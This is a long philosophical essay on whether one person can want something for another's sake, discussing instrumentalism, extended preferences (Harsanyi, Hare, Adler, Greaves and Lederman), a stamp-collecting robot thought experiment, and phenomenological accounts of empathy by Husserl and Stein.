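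It seems that an instrumentalist cannot want there to be no slavery in a world outside his models, since he does not believe that talk of such a world adds anything. One instrumentalist answered that he prefers models describing a society without slavery to be accurate, meaning that later tests confirm them. He uses models that might turn out to be accurate where other people use possible worlds. On this account, Ana prefers that a model in which Ben hears the concert on Friday prove accurate.

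Ana would not necessarily get what she wants by adopting the model she likes, because adopting a model does not make it accurate. If she adopts one in which Ben went to the concert, and he writes that he spent the evening with a cold, the model has failed. So the translation distinguishes Ana's preference from a preference for a comforting belief, at least when she can expect to hear the truth.

Critics have also asked how posting a ticket could make any difference. If Ana only ever deals with models and inputs, it is unclear how her action changes later inputs, or why a model fitted to past inputs should predict new ones. One critic imagines a sealed box with ten lights and a dial with ten positions. Positions one, two and three have lit the first, second and third lights. Everyone expects position four to light the fourth, and the critic thinks this expectation is reasonable only if something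 inside the box connects the dial to the lights.

The instrumentalist replies that accurate prediction is sometimes possible, which is all he needs, and that the realist cannot explain where reality comes from either. This seems to me a fair answer about Ana's choice.

Ana's model can include her own actions. If it predicts cheerful letters about music when she posts the ticket and none when she does not, she can use it to decide whether to post the ticket. A realist can explain why the prediction works, but Ana does not need that explanation to act on it. Some instrumentalists go further and say that decisions are an illusion and that people who deliberate are only finding out which possible world they are in. Translating Ana's preference into one about her own experiences and predictions does not depend on this further claim.

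Another objection is that the theory is inconsistent about minds. The instrumentalist describes a model as a mental construct, which suggests that minds come before models, but he also says that a mind is itself a model. One critic compares this to claiming that every red box is inside a blue box and every blue box is inside a red one. The instrumentalist responded by asking what "true" means here and how one would test it. That misses the point, since the critic was objecting to an inconsistency rather than a failed prediction.

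Carnap had a better answer. According to Lewis, he held that the original experiences from which everything is constructed are "without a subject", and that one's own self is constructed just as other people's are. An instrumentalist could similarly begin with inputs that belong to nobody and introduce both Ana and Ben later as parts of the model. This removes the circle, but he must still explain why the inputs that test the model should all be the ones we would ordinarily call Ana's.

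The most damaging objection is that this view can recommend self-deception. Suppose that if Ana posts the ticket, there is an 80 per cent chance that Ben will go and that she will later have good evidence of it. Alternatively, she can keep the ticket, pay a forger to write letters from Ben, and have a hypnotist remove her memory of the arrangement, which gives her a 99 per cent chance that everything she later experiences will fit a model in which Ben heard the concert. If she wants only that such a model pass her later tests, she ought to hire the forger. An experience machine, a device that supplies convincing false experiences, would satisfy that preference even better.

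Realists deceive themselves too, as the instrumentalist points out, but a realist who deceives himself about Ben fails to get what he wanted, whereas Ana would have satisfied the translated preference. Since the instrumentalist does not want to be deceived either, the translation has probably left out part of what he wants. He could add that the model must pass tests that nobody has rigged. But a rigged test is one that gives the result "Ben heard it" whether or not he did, so the amendment relies on the distinction that the translation was supposed to replace.

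### The thermostat and the stamp collector

A different argument for the same conclusion accepts that there is an external world but denies that preferences are about it. A thermostat switches on the heating when its sensor reads below a set temperature. If someone holds a candle to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes, even though people say the thermostat "wants" the room to be warm. Any purpose concerning the room belongs to whoever made or installed the device.

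According to this argument, people work in the same way. Ana's brain cannot evaluate Friday evening itself, so it builds a picture of the evening from past experiences and reacts to that. Her pleasant reaction to the picture sends her to the post box. When she says her preference is about Ben, she mistakes a relation between parts of her own picture for a relation between herself and the world.

The argument's defender thinks it is useful in practice, because people who remember that they are reacting to a picture will notice when the picture is wrong. For example, Ana may have been so pleased with her idea that she never asked whether Ben likes the composer. The advice is good but fits the theory badly, because failing to ask is a mistake only if Ana wants something for Ben that her picture might misrepresent. If she wanted only the pleasant reaction, asking him would risk spoiling it with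 no benefit to her.

The argument may also prove too much, because beliefs are in people's heads too. By the same reasoning, Ana's belief that Ben owns a piano would be about her picture, and the theorist's beliefs about thermostats would be about his. One critic notes that a sheet of paper on the Earth can carry an equation describing the Earth's orbit. The defender replies that knowledge could in principle exist in mechanical form, without a human, while "preference" is only a label that observers attach to behaviour. But if so, an observer has to look at which outcomes the behaviour tends to bring about, and many of those are outside the head.

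The argument is right that Ana has to choose using the picture she has now. If all pigs acquired human-like minds overnight, a person's opinion of pig farming would not change until they heard the news. But it does not follow that Ana is choosing between pictures she will have later. Her present picture can represent a future in which Ben hears the concert and she wrongly believes that he stayed at home, and it can represent that future as better than one in which he stays at home and she happily believes that he went.

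A story about a robot illustrates the same point. The robot takes whichever trinkets will leave it with the most stamps, so some philosophers call it a stamp collector. They then discover that it has only a few sensors and a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and how they would change if it acted. They conclude that it cannot really be collecting stamps, which are outside its head, and must instead be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

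The robot's program has no more direct access to its memory than to its stamps, since both are physical things that its outputs can affect. The philosophers assume that it has direct access only to its memory. They have also tried to explain why the robot chooses stamps by saying that it chooses a high counter, which leaves choosing itself unexplained. A proper explanation would describe a procedure. The program uses the world model to predict how many stamps the robot will have after each available action, then outputs the action with the highest prediction.

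Someone could build a robot that predicted the value of its counter instead. The two designs behave differently, so an experiment can distinguish them. The experimenter offers the robot in the story a choice between one stamp and an increase of ten in its counter with no stamps, and it takes the stamp. The philosophers respond by inventing a second quantity, which the robot supposedly gains by refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter. When it turns down even larger increases, they invent a third.

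People sometimes explain generosity this way. If a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they say the pleasure of choosing to do so must have outweighed everything else. If a theory adds a new pleasure whenever a choice does not fit, no choice can refute it, so it does not explain why people choose as they do.

The story shows that a system with an internal model need not be pursuing an internal reading. It does not show that human beings resemble the stamp collector, which depends on what they choose. It also does not refute instrumentalism, because the experimenter can see both the stamps and the counter, and an instrumentalist can treat them as two parts of a model that predicts what the experimenter will observe. Ben's evening is harder for an instrumentalist to account for, because Ana may never observe it.

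### Where the translation of Ana's preference holds and where it fails

The instrumentalist says that Ana wants a model containing Ben's evening to be accurate, but he can mean three different things by "accurate". The model might have to fit what Ana will actually experience, what she would have experienced if she had gone to look, or everyone's experiences, including Ben's. The second reading resembles the conditional statements that Carnap used for "A is now joyful". The table compares these readings with Ana's wish as she would ordinarily describe it, and its last row uses Lewis's robot.

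| What happens | Ben hears the concert | Fits what Ana will experience | Fits what Ana would have observed in the hall | Fits everyone's experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben goes and writes a truthful letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben stays at home and writes a lie that Ana never discovers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ben goes, his letter gets lost, and all Ana's evidence suggests that he stayed at home | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
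| A body just like Ben's sits in the hall and weeps, but experiences nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If only Ana's actual experiences count, the translation works in the first row and fails in the others. In ordinary life the failures would be less common than the table suggests, because lies tend to be discovered. Ben might forget next year which symphony he claimed to have heard, or a friend might mention seeing him elsewhere that night. A model in which he lied would then predict Ana's experiences better than one in which he told the truth. The translation still fails when the lie is good enough to go undetected, or when Ana hears nothing more from him.

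In those cases two models, one with a truthful Ben and one with a liar, predict exactly the same experiences for Ana. Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics also look different but give the same predictions, and instrumentalists see no need to ask which is correct. If they say the same about Ben, then Ana's preference for the truthful model is like a preference for matrices over waves, and she has no reason to care which one she gets. Choosing the simpler model does not solve the problem, because a truthful letter is usually a simpler explanation than an elaborate deception, so Ana's preference would usually count as satisfied even when Ben had lied well.

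The reading in terms of what Ana would have observed does much better. If she had gone to the hall on Friday, she would have found Ben's seat empty in the case in the second row of the table and occupied in the case in the third. This captures most of what people mean when they say that the truth was there to discover. But Ana did not go, so these experiences never take place, and the instrumentalist has to say that there is a fact about what they would have been. A realist would explain that fact by saying that Ben was or was not in the seat. The instrumentalist can treat it as a basic fact, but he then accepts facts that make no difference to any experience Ana will ever have, the kind he wanted to avoid.

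This reading still fails in the last row. Nothing Ana could have observed in the hall would distinguish Ben from a body that behaves just as he does but experiences nothing. Most people would rightly ignore this possibility in practice, but it matters here because it isolates the part of Ana's wish that concerns Ben's experience, and the translation leaves that part out.

Only the reading that includes everyone's experiences matches Ana's wish in all four rows. Some instrumentalists seem to want this reading. When a critic objected that the universe would apparently stop existing once he died and had no more experiences to predict, an instrumentalist replied that a decent model would not centre on one person, and that his definition had never specified whose future experiences counted. This sensible reply lets the instrumentalist say that Ana wants a model to be accurate about what Ben will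 hear. But it also commits him to the other-minds claim, that experiences occur whether or not Ana ever has evidence of them. He can still decline to speak of a physical world beyond all experience, but he has accepted the part of realism that Ana's preference requires.

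## The view that the preference comes from imagining being the friend

If Ana's wish is partly about an experience she will never have, we need to explain how she can think about it. The obvious suggestion is that she imagines having it. On this view, she builds "I want Ben to have this" from a thought about herself, "I would want this if I were Ben, with his tastes."

The idea goes back to what the Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith called sympathy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described it as a kind of contagion. When Ana sees Ben smile, she forms an idea of his pleasure, and the idea becomes so lively that she feels pleasure herself. Smith gave imagination a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that we enter into other people's feelings by imagining that we have their character as well as their circumstances. A man who offers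 condolences to a friend whose only son has died imagines what he would suffer if he were really the friend, rather than what he himself would suffer if he had a son and lost him. Smith concluded that this grief is not at all selfish, because the man feels it entirely on his friend's account.

In *An Epistemic Case for Empathy*, Steinberg (2014) illustrates Smith's distinction with the example of Turkish Delight. If I feel disgust while you happily eat a piece, I am only imagining myself in your position. To empathise with you, I would at least have to take into account that you like it.

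Smith may be right that a man who imagines being his friend ends up grieving for him. But later, much more exact versions of the idea make it doubtful that imagining alone produces the concern.

### Harsanyi's ranking of lives

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to know how anyone can compare the welfare of different people. Jeremy Bentham had already seen the difficulty when he likened adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears, a remark the game theorist Binmore (2009) quotes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Economists usually measure a person's welfare by her preferences, which makes the difficulty worse. Ana's and Ben's preferences show which outcomes are better for each of them, but not whether Ana at the opera is better off than Ben on a mountain.

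From 1953 onwards, Harsanyi developed a solution in which one person ranks both lives by imagining each from the inside. Adler (2014) sets out the procedure in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. To assess Ben's life in some outcome, Ana imagines having his circumstances in that outcome, such as his body, income, health and social position, together with his tastes. She does the same for another person or outcome, and asks which bundle she would rather have. In symbols, if *A*ᵢ(*x*) stands for person *i*'s circumstances in outcome *x*, and *R*ᵢ for his tastes, she ranks (*x*, *i*) at least as high as (*y*, *j*) if and only if she wants *A*ᵢ(*x*) with *R*ᵢ at least as much as *A*ⱼ(*y*) with *R*ⱼ. Economists call such a ranking an *extended preference*, another name for an empathic preference.

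Suppose that Ana loves opera and is afraid of heights, while Ben loves heights and cannot stand opera. Each could spend Saturday at the opera or climbing a sea cliff, so Ana has four pairs of person and situation to rank. She gives 10 to her favourite, being herself at the opera, and 0 to her least favourite, being herself on the cliff. She uses gambles to score the other two. If certainly being Ben on the cliff seems to her exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of being herself at the opera and a 20 per cent chance of being herself on the cliff, she gives being Ben on the cliff an 8.

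| Ana imagines being | Ana's number |
|---|---|
| Ana at the opera, with Ana's tastes | 10 |
| Ben on the cliff, with Ben's tastes | 8 |
| Ben at the opera, with Ben's tastes | 3 |
| Ana on the cliff, with Ana's tastes | 0 |

If Ana had imagined Ben's climb with her own fear of heights, she would have rated it close to 0. By including his tastes, she can see that a day she would hate would be good for him.

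Harsanyi used such rankings to model moral judgement. He proposed that an impartial person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone involved. If Ana and Ben have to spend Saturday together, the opera averages 6.5 and the cliff averages 4, so an impartial Ana would choose the opera. If they can separate, she would send Ben to the cliff and go to the opera herself, for an average of 9. But Ana knows that she will not be Ben on Saturday. She would choose by these averages if she were impartial between herself and Ben, but she could accept every number and still not want to be impartial.

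### One ranking, three attitudes to Ben

According to the table, climbing would be better than opera by 5 points for anyone who was Ben. That doesn't determine whether Ana wants Ben to climb. Suppose she is going to the opera in any case, and can either give him her spare ticket or arrange a day's climbing for him. Arranging the climb would be some trouble for her, equivalent to a loss of 1 point on the same scale. If each point of Ben's counts for *w* of her own, she gains 5*w* − 1 by arranging it.

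| Ana's attitude to Ben | *w* | Gain from arranging the climb | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is fond of him | 0.5 | 1.5 | Arranges the climb |
| She is indifferent to him | 0 | −1 | Does not take the trouble |
| She dislikes him | −0.5 | −3.5 | Gives him the opera ticket and hopes he will be miserable |

Ana could fill in the same four numbers whatever her attitude. She learns by imagining being Ben that 5 points are at stake for him, but she doesn't learn what *w* should be. A spiteful Ana would need the ranking too, because without it she might send him up the cliff by mistake.

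This distinction is central to Binmore's theory of fairness, which is meant to explain how fairness could arise among people who do not love each other. In his terms, a loving mother's wish that her child eat is sympathetic and belongs to her own utility function, while Ana's four numbers represent only empathic (he writes "empathetic") preferences. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) presents his theory as replacing the metaphysical foundations of Harsanyi's theory with evolutionary arguments.

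Food sharing suggests why selfish creatures would evolve empathic preferences. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) explains that animals that share food insure themselves against hunger. A hunter who makes a kill today may come home with nothing tomorrow. To agree on how much a lucky hunter should hand over, he has to compare being a lucky hunter who gives up some meat with being an unlucky one who receives it. He can do this without caring about anybody else, since he expects to be in both positions sooner or later. When he imagines being in the other hunter's place, he is predicting his own future. Ana is not doing that when she imagines being her friend, because she will never be a person who enjoys hanging from a cliff.

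Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, doubts Binmore's account of how fairness evolved. Binmore assumes that people have purely self-regarding preferences, so he has to claim that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to stop free riders. Seabright argues that intuitions about justice would have given nobody an advantage in such a society, so it is hard to see why they evolved. This is a problem for Binmore's history, but the distinction between the two kinds of preference does not depend on that history and would still be needed if human beings were kind by nature.

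### Hare's attempt to get from knowledge to concern

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare claimed that if Ana fully knows how strongly Ben wants to climb, including what it is like to want it that much, then she must have an equally strong preference that *she* climb if she were in his place with his tastes. His reason was that thinking of an imagined person as "I" partly consists in taking that person's side. On this view, someone who said, "That would be me, and I would be in agony, but I have no objection," would not really be thinking of the sufferer as himself.

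This gives Ana a preference about what happens to her in a hypothetical case. To reach a conclusion about Ben, Hare added that moral judgements are universal, so anyone who says he ought to do something to another person must accept the same treatment in an exactly similar case with their positions reversed. He applied this to a driver who wants to move someone's bicycle so that he can park. Suppose the driver's preference has a strength of 5 and the owner's preference that the bicycle stay put has a strength of 2. Once the driver knows this, he also prefers, with a strength of 2, that the bicycle stay put in the case where he is its owner. He needs one rule for both cases, so he weighs 5 against 2 and may move the bicycle. When more people are involved, he adds up everyone's preferences in the same way, and Hare hoped to derive utilitarianism from this reasoning.

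This argument has a gap, which the philosopher Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem and has tried to fill in work with Bertil Strömberg. The driver wants the bicycle moved in the actual situation and left alone in an imaginary situation where it is his. Both preferences could be satisfied, so it is unclear why he has to weigh one against the other. Zeno Vendler had suggested that there is only one situation. On Vendler's view, when the driver imagines being the owner, he imagines the actual world from the owner's point of view, so his two preferences concern the same bicycle and do conflict.

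Rabinowicz finds that Vendler's move removes this problem but creates another that may be worse. If there is only one situation, Hare's principle implies that a driver who fully understands the owner must himself want the bicycle to stay where it is today, as strongly as the owner does. That is much harder to believe than the claim about an imaginary case. A spiteful Ana who understood Ben would have to want him to enjoy himself, and it is not obvious that she would.

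According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, later generations are unlikely to accept Hare's theory as logically valid. Even if it were valid, it would not explain much about friendship. Hare allowed that a person can escape the argument by refusing to make moral judgements. If Ana makes them, the argument requires her to give the wishes of any stranger who likes climbing as much weight as Ben's, but her wish for Ben presumably does not come from a universal rule.

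### What "if I were Ben" could mean

The example has so far assumed that Ana can make sense of being Ben, which Adler doubts. He imagines Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. On Harsanyi's view, she compares a state of affairs in which Sue Dean rules Egypt in the first century BC with one in which Sue Dean writes *Hamlet*. But Sue Dean plausibly could not have been born two thousand years before she was, in which case she would be ranking impossible states of affairs. If she could have been, some other feature of her presumably could not have been different, and the same difficulty arises when she imagines being anyone who lacks it.

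Adler considers several solutions. Sue might ignore whatever she could not have in common with Cleopatra and imagine the rest, but what she ignores may affect how well the life goes. She might instead imagine only the experiences, but then she could not distinguish Shakespeare from "Fakespeare", who has exactly the same experiences and believes he is writing masterpieces, though his plays are junk. Most people would think Shakespeare's life is better.

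Sue Dean might also think "I am Cleopatra" as an actor does, without thinking that Sue Dean is Cleopatra. Adler objects that if she knows who she is, she is ranking fictions, and people often enjoy in fiction what they would hate in life. Sue might like a story about a contented accountant less than one about a ruined addict who dies just as she resolves to reform. If Sue forgot who she was, she could treat the two lives as real possibilities, but Adler thinks she would then lack information that a sound preference requires, such as whether her parents had indoctrinated her.

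Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that the actor's kind of thought is good enough. They start from a case by the philosopher John Perry, in which he knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but does not realise that he is the one. When he finds out, he straightens the torn sack in his trolley. He does so because he believes that *he himself* is making a mess, which differs from believing that John Perry is making one. Philosophers call such beliefs *de se*. A madman called Heimson might likewise believe that he is Hume while knowing that Heimson is not Hume. Greaves and Lederman argue that if such beliefs make sense, so do the corresponding preferences. Ana does not have to be mad or forgetful to have these preferences, because people can prefer what they know is not the case. A patient who knows that she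 will stay ill can still prefer to be cured.

Greaves and Lederman represent these preferences using *centred worlds*. A centred world pairs a complete way things might be with one person in it, the centre. When Ana ranks being Ben on the cliff above being Ben at the opera, she compares two centred worlds that both have Ben at the centre. In ordinary preferences, the centre is usually the person who has the preference. So when Ana wishes that Ben go climbing, she compares the same two courses of events with herself at the centre of both.

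Ana's four numbers could not express the wish because the table of four pairs specifies what the imagined person is doing and leaves out the other person. Two people and two activities give four ways the Saturday could go, and two possible centres make eight centred worlds. To state what Ana wants for Ben, we have to compare being Ana at the opera while Ben climbs with being Ana at the opera while Ben suffers in the next seat. She can, without contradiction, rank these two in a different order from the corresponding pair with Ben at the centre, and if she dislikes him, she will reverse the order.

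One could add the missing information by including in each imagined life what happens to everyone else. But then the ranking may no longer show who is better off, which Adler calls the "wrong kind of preference" problem. He describes five people with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. An impartial spectator might not care whether she was the poorest or the richest, since the same five incomes exist either way. Yet the richest person is better off, other things being equal. So Ana's ranking of lives must include other people to express her concern for Ben, but her concern for others can then distort her estimate of what is good for him.

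### Whose tastes decide

"What I would want if I were Ben" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean what Ana would want if she came to have Ben's tastes, which is what Ben wants. It can also mean what Ana, as she is now, wants for the case in which she is Ben. Hare's principle implies that these two preferences always match if she knows enough.

A case that Greaves and Lederman take from John Broome suggests otherwise. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking. Greaves and Lederman add that she may think so little of a banker's values that, even if she had to have them, she would rather be a frustrated academic than a contented banker. She could prefer this without misunderstanding bankers. Similarly, if Ana regards opera as one of the great human achievements and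 climbing as a way of showing off, she may prefer that, if she were Ben, she would be at the opera, even if it bored her. Her 8 and her 3 would then change places, and if she cared about Ben and relied on this ranking, she would give him a day he would hate.

Harsanyi excluded such rankings with a Principle of Acceptance, which requires anyone comparing two of Ben's possible lives to follow Ben's own preference between them. He saw this as respecting people's own judgement of their interests. Greaves and Lederman reply that Ana can let Ben choose his own Saturday and still prefer opera in the case where she is Ben. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that anyone who truly imagines being Ben must transform himself into Ben, and so will share Ben's preferences. But two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react to it differently.

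Harsanyi also believed that everyone's extended preferences ultimately agree. Tastes have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and he thought that once people included these causes in the lives they were imagining, they would rank the lives the same way. Broome replies that Olga's own upbringing still shapes how she ranks the lives, including those with a banker's upbringing.

If people disagree in this way, it is hard to extract a measure of welfare from their rankings. Suppose that Ana would rather live her own life in world W than in world Z, and that Ben would also rather live his in W. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana in Z than Ben in W, and rather be Ben in Z than Ana in W. Each person's ranking is consistent, provided that Ana and Ben disagree about which of the other's two lives is preferable. Now take a theory that lets each person's preferences decide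 what is better for that person, and that also follows any ranking on which everyone agrees. It must place

- Ana in W above Ana in Z, because Ana prefers it;
- Ana in Z above Ben in W, because everyone does;
- Ben in W above Ben in Z, because Ben prefers it;
- Ben in Z above Ana in W, because everyone does.

The list ends where it began, with Ana in W both above and below everything else.

Greaves and Lederman conclude that a theory that bases welfare on extended preferences has three options, all unattractive. If it allows people like Olga, it fails to respect each person's preferences about their own life. If it requires rational people to prefer whatever is in fact better, but lets them disagree where neither life is better, a single eccentric who regards education as a curse is enough to make most comparisons between people impossible. If it requires complete agreement, it explains welfare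 by what rational people prefer, and rationality partly by preferring what is better. This is like saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that they count as rational because they believe such truths.

These results matter more to economists than to Ana, who wants something for one friend and does not need a scale that covers everyone. But they affect the proposal that her wish comes from imagining being Ben. If she imagines being him but keeps her own values, she may want something for him that he does not want. She needs a reason to defer to his values instead, and caring about him is an obvious one.

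### Starting from sympathy

Adler's own account begins with that care. Harsanyi asked Sue Dean to imagine being Cleopatra. Adler instead asks her to care only about Cleopatra for a moment, and then to consider whether she would prefer that Cleopatra die of a snakebite or that the Romans imprison her for life. Sue can answer without supposing that she was born in Egypt. Adler also thinks that moral or aesthetic preferences of the wrong kind will not influence her answer, because her sympathy is for Cleopatra alone.

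The method works less well for comparisons between two people, because nobody can care exclusively about both at once, so Adler asks instead for a judgement about which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief, not a preference, and so cannot be used to defend the theory that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Adler also admits that his account is circular, because it uses sympathy to explain what is good for someone, and sympathy involves wanting what is good for that person. He compares this to explaining redness as what looks red to normal observers, a circularity many philosophers regard as harmless.

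Adler changes the order of explanation. He takes it for granted that one person can want something for another and uses this to explain comparisons of welfare, so he cannot also use those comparisons to explain the wanting. He also allows sympathy to be paternalistic, since a person who cares wholeheartedly about a friend may put the friend's health ahead of his enjoyment. Ana might therefore care about Ben and still give him the opera ticket because she believes it would do him good. She would then want something for him that she would not have chosen if she had deferred to his tastes.

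### Whether Caligula understands

Adler quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who describes a child on the verge of falling down a well. Darwall observes that a bystander may feel the child's fear in imagination and still respond with indifference or even sadism. Philosophers often use an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula as an example. He understands exactly how his victims feel, and the more vividly he understands it, the more he enjoys it. If such a person is possible, full understanding does not have to produce concern.

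Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that he is impossible. The argument concerns what he calls intrinsic attitudes, meaning attitudes to suffering because of what it is, as opposed to what it leads to. In outline, it goes like this:

1. To understand fully that someone is suffering, one must represent that person's suffering by means of a similar experience, such as a vivid memory or a simulation.
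2. An episode of suffering has a certain overall degree of unpleasantness, which belongs to the person's experience as a whole.
3. Anyone who values something must, in the right conditions, feel positively about it. For suffering, these are conditions in which one is experiencing or simulating it.
4. The positive feeling would make the whole experience less unpleasant, so it would no longer match the suffering that it was supposed to represent.
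5. Anyone who fully understands another person's suffering and takes an intrinsic attitude to it can therefore only be against it.

If we rate the victim's experience at −7 and Caligula's delight at 3, Caligula's state as a whole is −4. His enjoyment means he no longer has an accurate sample of what his victim feels. Being against the suffering would not make the sample inaccurate, because, in Gularte's view, suffering already includes an aversion to itself.

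A natural reply is that Caligula could keep his picture of the victim's agony separate from his delight. Gularte answers that only a sealed-off part of Caligula's mind would then understand, not Caligula himself. But Caligula could instead imagine an experience of −10, so that his delight brings the total to −7 and it matches the victim's agony again. Gularte discusses a similar move for one's own suffering, and replies that an experience that includes liking it differs from the original. That is true, but Gularte's argument requires Caligula to match only the overall degree of unpleasantness, and by that standard the sample seems accurate.

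The premise about understanding is also very demanding. It implies that a woman who remembers her own grief well but is not reliving it now does not fully understand a grieving friend. Gularte acknowledges that this premise probably needs the most support and presents his conclusion as conditional on it. Steinberg thinks experience may be an especially vivid and usable way of grasping facts that are in principle available by other means. If so, a Caligula who relives the agony in the morning and enjoys his memory of it in the afternoon may still grasp all the facts about his victim, only less vividly.

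Steinberg also reports that psychopaths are often good at working out what other people think and feel but show little emotional response to it. He denies that they have empathy, because he defines empathy as both sharing a feeling and recognising it as another person's. This definition already includes some of the emotional response that psychopaths lack, so his denial does not show that a person who only knows what another feels must respond to it.

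Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Ana's friendship requires. A person could still understand suffering fully and take no attitude to it. The argument also leaves open what someone who is against the suffering will do. Caligula might stop imagining his victims and let the torture continue, much as Piper's overwhelmed sympathiser retreats into privacy. Gularte suggests that a parallel argument applies to happiness, so that if Ana fully understood Ben's joy on the cliff and took an attitude to it, she would be in favour of it. But the same would be true of anyone else's joy on the cliff, so this would not explain why she went to the trouble of arranging a day out for Ben.

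### Imagining Ben and supposing that he exists

People can imagine being someone who does not exist. Ana can rank being Sherlock Holmes with a difficult case above being Sherlock Holmes with nothing to do, and she can get his tastes right. A solipsist could also fill in the table of four numbers if he treated "being Ben" as a description of experiences he might have had.

The formal theories do not account for Ben's existence either, since Adler, like Greaves and Lederman, assumes for simplicity that everyone under consideration exists in every outcome. Gularte comes closer to the question by comparing two friends of the biblical Job, who are thinking about Job's experience of biting into a mealy apple. Eliphaz vividly recalls the sensation and adds in words that Job is having it. Bildad uses his vivid image to represent Job's own sensation, as a reader does with an engrossing biography.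 Gularte thinks Bildad understands more, but concedes that even Bildad may not fully appreciate that Job exists, is distinct from him, and is just as truly a subject of experience. Bildad could therefore have the image without fully grasping these facts, which make up most of the other-minds claim.

Someone who doubts that claim might still try to state Ana's wish as a hypothetical: "If I were Ben on Saturday, I would be enjoying the climb." This may describe an imaginary case in which Ana has Ben's tastes and is on the cliff, and then it can be true even if the real Ben stays at home or never existed. Or it may be about Ben as he actually is on Saturday, and then it is true only if he exists and is enjoying the climb. Only the second reading captures Ana's wish, because she does not get what she wants if Ben stays at home, however accurately she imagines the climb.

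## The view that recognising other people comes before any idea of an objective world

Carnap tried to construct Ben's mind out of Ana's experiences, and Nagel asked her to see herself as one person among others in a world that contains them all. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought that both had started in the wrong place. They held that Ana can think of a world that exists regardless of what she thinks about it only because she already recognises other people. She does not start with the idea of an objective world and then discover that some of the things in it have minds. If they are right, she need not establish that such a world exists before she may want something for Ben.

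### Husserl: one piano, two places to stand

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, which describes how things appear to consciousness and leaves aside whether they exist. A philosopher who studies only his own consciousness seems bound to end up a solipsist. Husserl answers this charge in the fifth of his *Cartesian Meditations*, which grew out of lectures he gave in 1929. Commentators have mostly discussed what he says there about other minds, but *Intentionality and the public world* (1990) points out that his initial topic was the objective world. He wanted to know what it means for a thing to be there for everyone, and he thought the answer depends on other people.

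Suppose Ana and Ben are standing on opposite sides of a grand piano. Applied to them, Husserl's account goes like this:

1. Ana sets aside everything in her experience whose meaning refers to other people. The piano is no longer an instrument that somebody built, or even a thing that anyone else could see. This is more drastic than imagining that she is alone, because the sole survivor of a plague would still live among things that others could have seen.
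2. She is left with things spread out in space around her, and one of them is special. She feels touch and warmth in her own body, moves it directly, and can explore one hand with the other.
3. Across the piano is a body that resembles hers. When two similar things appear together, we group them, and the meaning of one carries over to the other. Husserl calls this pairing, and he denies that it is an inference. A child who has once understood what scissors are for sees the next pair as scissors at a glance. Ana likewise sees Ben's body as one that somebody feels and moves from the inside.
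4. It is not a second body of her own, because she can never have the feelings in it. She can walk round the piano to see its back, but no walk will give her Ben's sensations. If she had them directly, they would be hers, and she and Ben would be the same person.
5. Ana's body is always "here" and Ben's is "there". She could go over there, and the piano would then look different to her. She takes him to see it now as she would see it from his place. She cannot have both views at once, so the view from there belongs to somebody else.
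6. The body she sees is the same one that Ben feels from the inside, so the piano she sees is also the one he sees. It is now an objective thing, which looks one way from here and another way from there.

In this order of explanation, the first thing Ana recognises as other than herself is Ben, and the objective piano comes afterwards.

Lewis left open how anyone can think of a pain as someone else's, and the fourth step helps with this problem. For Husserl, Ben's experience is his partly because Ana cannot have it. She can still have evidence about it, as long as his behaviour keeps making sense. If it stopped making sense, Husserl thinks, she would conclude that she had been looking at a pseudo-organism. He compares this with memory. Ana will never relive her tenth birthday, but she can check what happened by seeing whether her memories fit together. As with Lewis's toothaches, the comparison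 is imperfect, because Ana did once experience her birthday but has never had Ben's experience.

Pairing is the doubtful part of the account. Ana mostly feels her own body from within, whereas she sees Ben's from outside, so she can notice the likeness only if she has some idea of how she looks from across a room. Reynaert, in *Intersubjectivity and naturalism*, argues that regarding one's own body as an object already presupposes other people. This is a serious problem if Husserl meant to explain other people starting from solitary experience. Reynaert nevertheless thinks that encountering this problem fulfils Husserl's programme, because it shows that other people have a part in Ana's conception of herself as a human being in the world. That supports the claim that recognition comes first, but it leaves recognition unexplained.

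### Stein on another person's grief

Edith Stein, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Husserl, took our recognition of other people as her starting point and did not try to derive it from anything simpler. In *The essence of acts of empathy*, the opening part of the English edition of her 1917 book *On the Problem of Empathy*, Stein (1989) observes that all disputes about empathy assume that we experience other people and their experiences. Philosophers had argued about how this happens and whether it is legitimate, but Stein wanted to describe it first.

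Stein's empathy, as Svenaeus (2017) explains, is a feeling-based experience of another person's feeling, and it develops in three steps. Suppose Ben tells Ana that his brother has died. Ana first notices the grief in Ben's face. If she lets it draw her in, she stops looking at the grief and turns with him towards the loss of his brother. She then returns to his grief with a better understanding of it.

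Ana's empathy is her own present experience, but the grief she understands is Ben's. Remembering is similar in that she can recall an old joy without feeling joyful now, but that joy, unlike Ben's grief, was once her own.

For Stein, Ana's empathy is about Ben from the start, and imagination only fills in the details. This differs from the view that Ana simulates a feeling and then has to attach it to Ben. But Stein's description does not prove that Ben feels anything, since Ana would presumably go through the same three steps if a body just like his wept and felt nothing.

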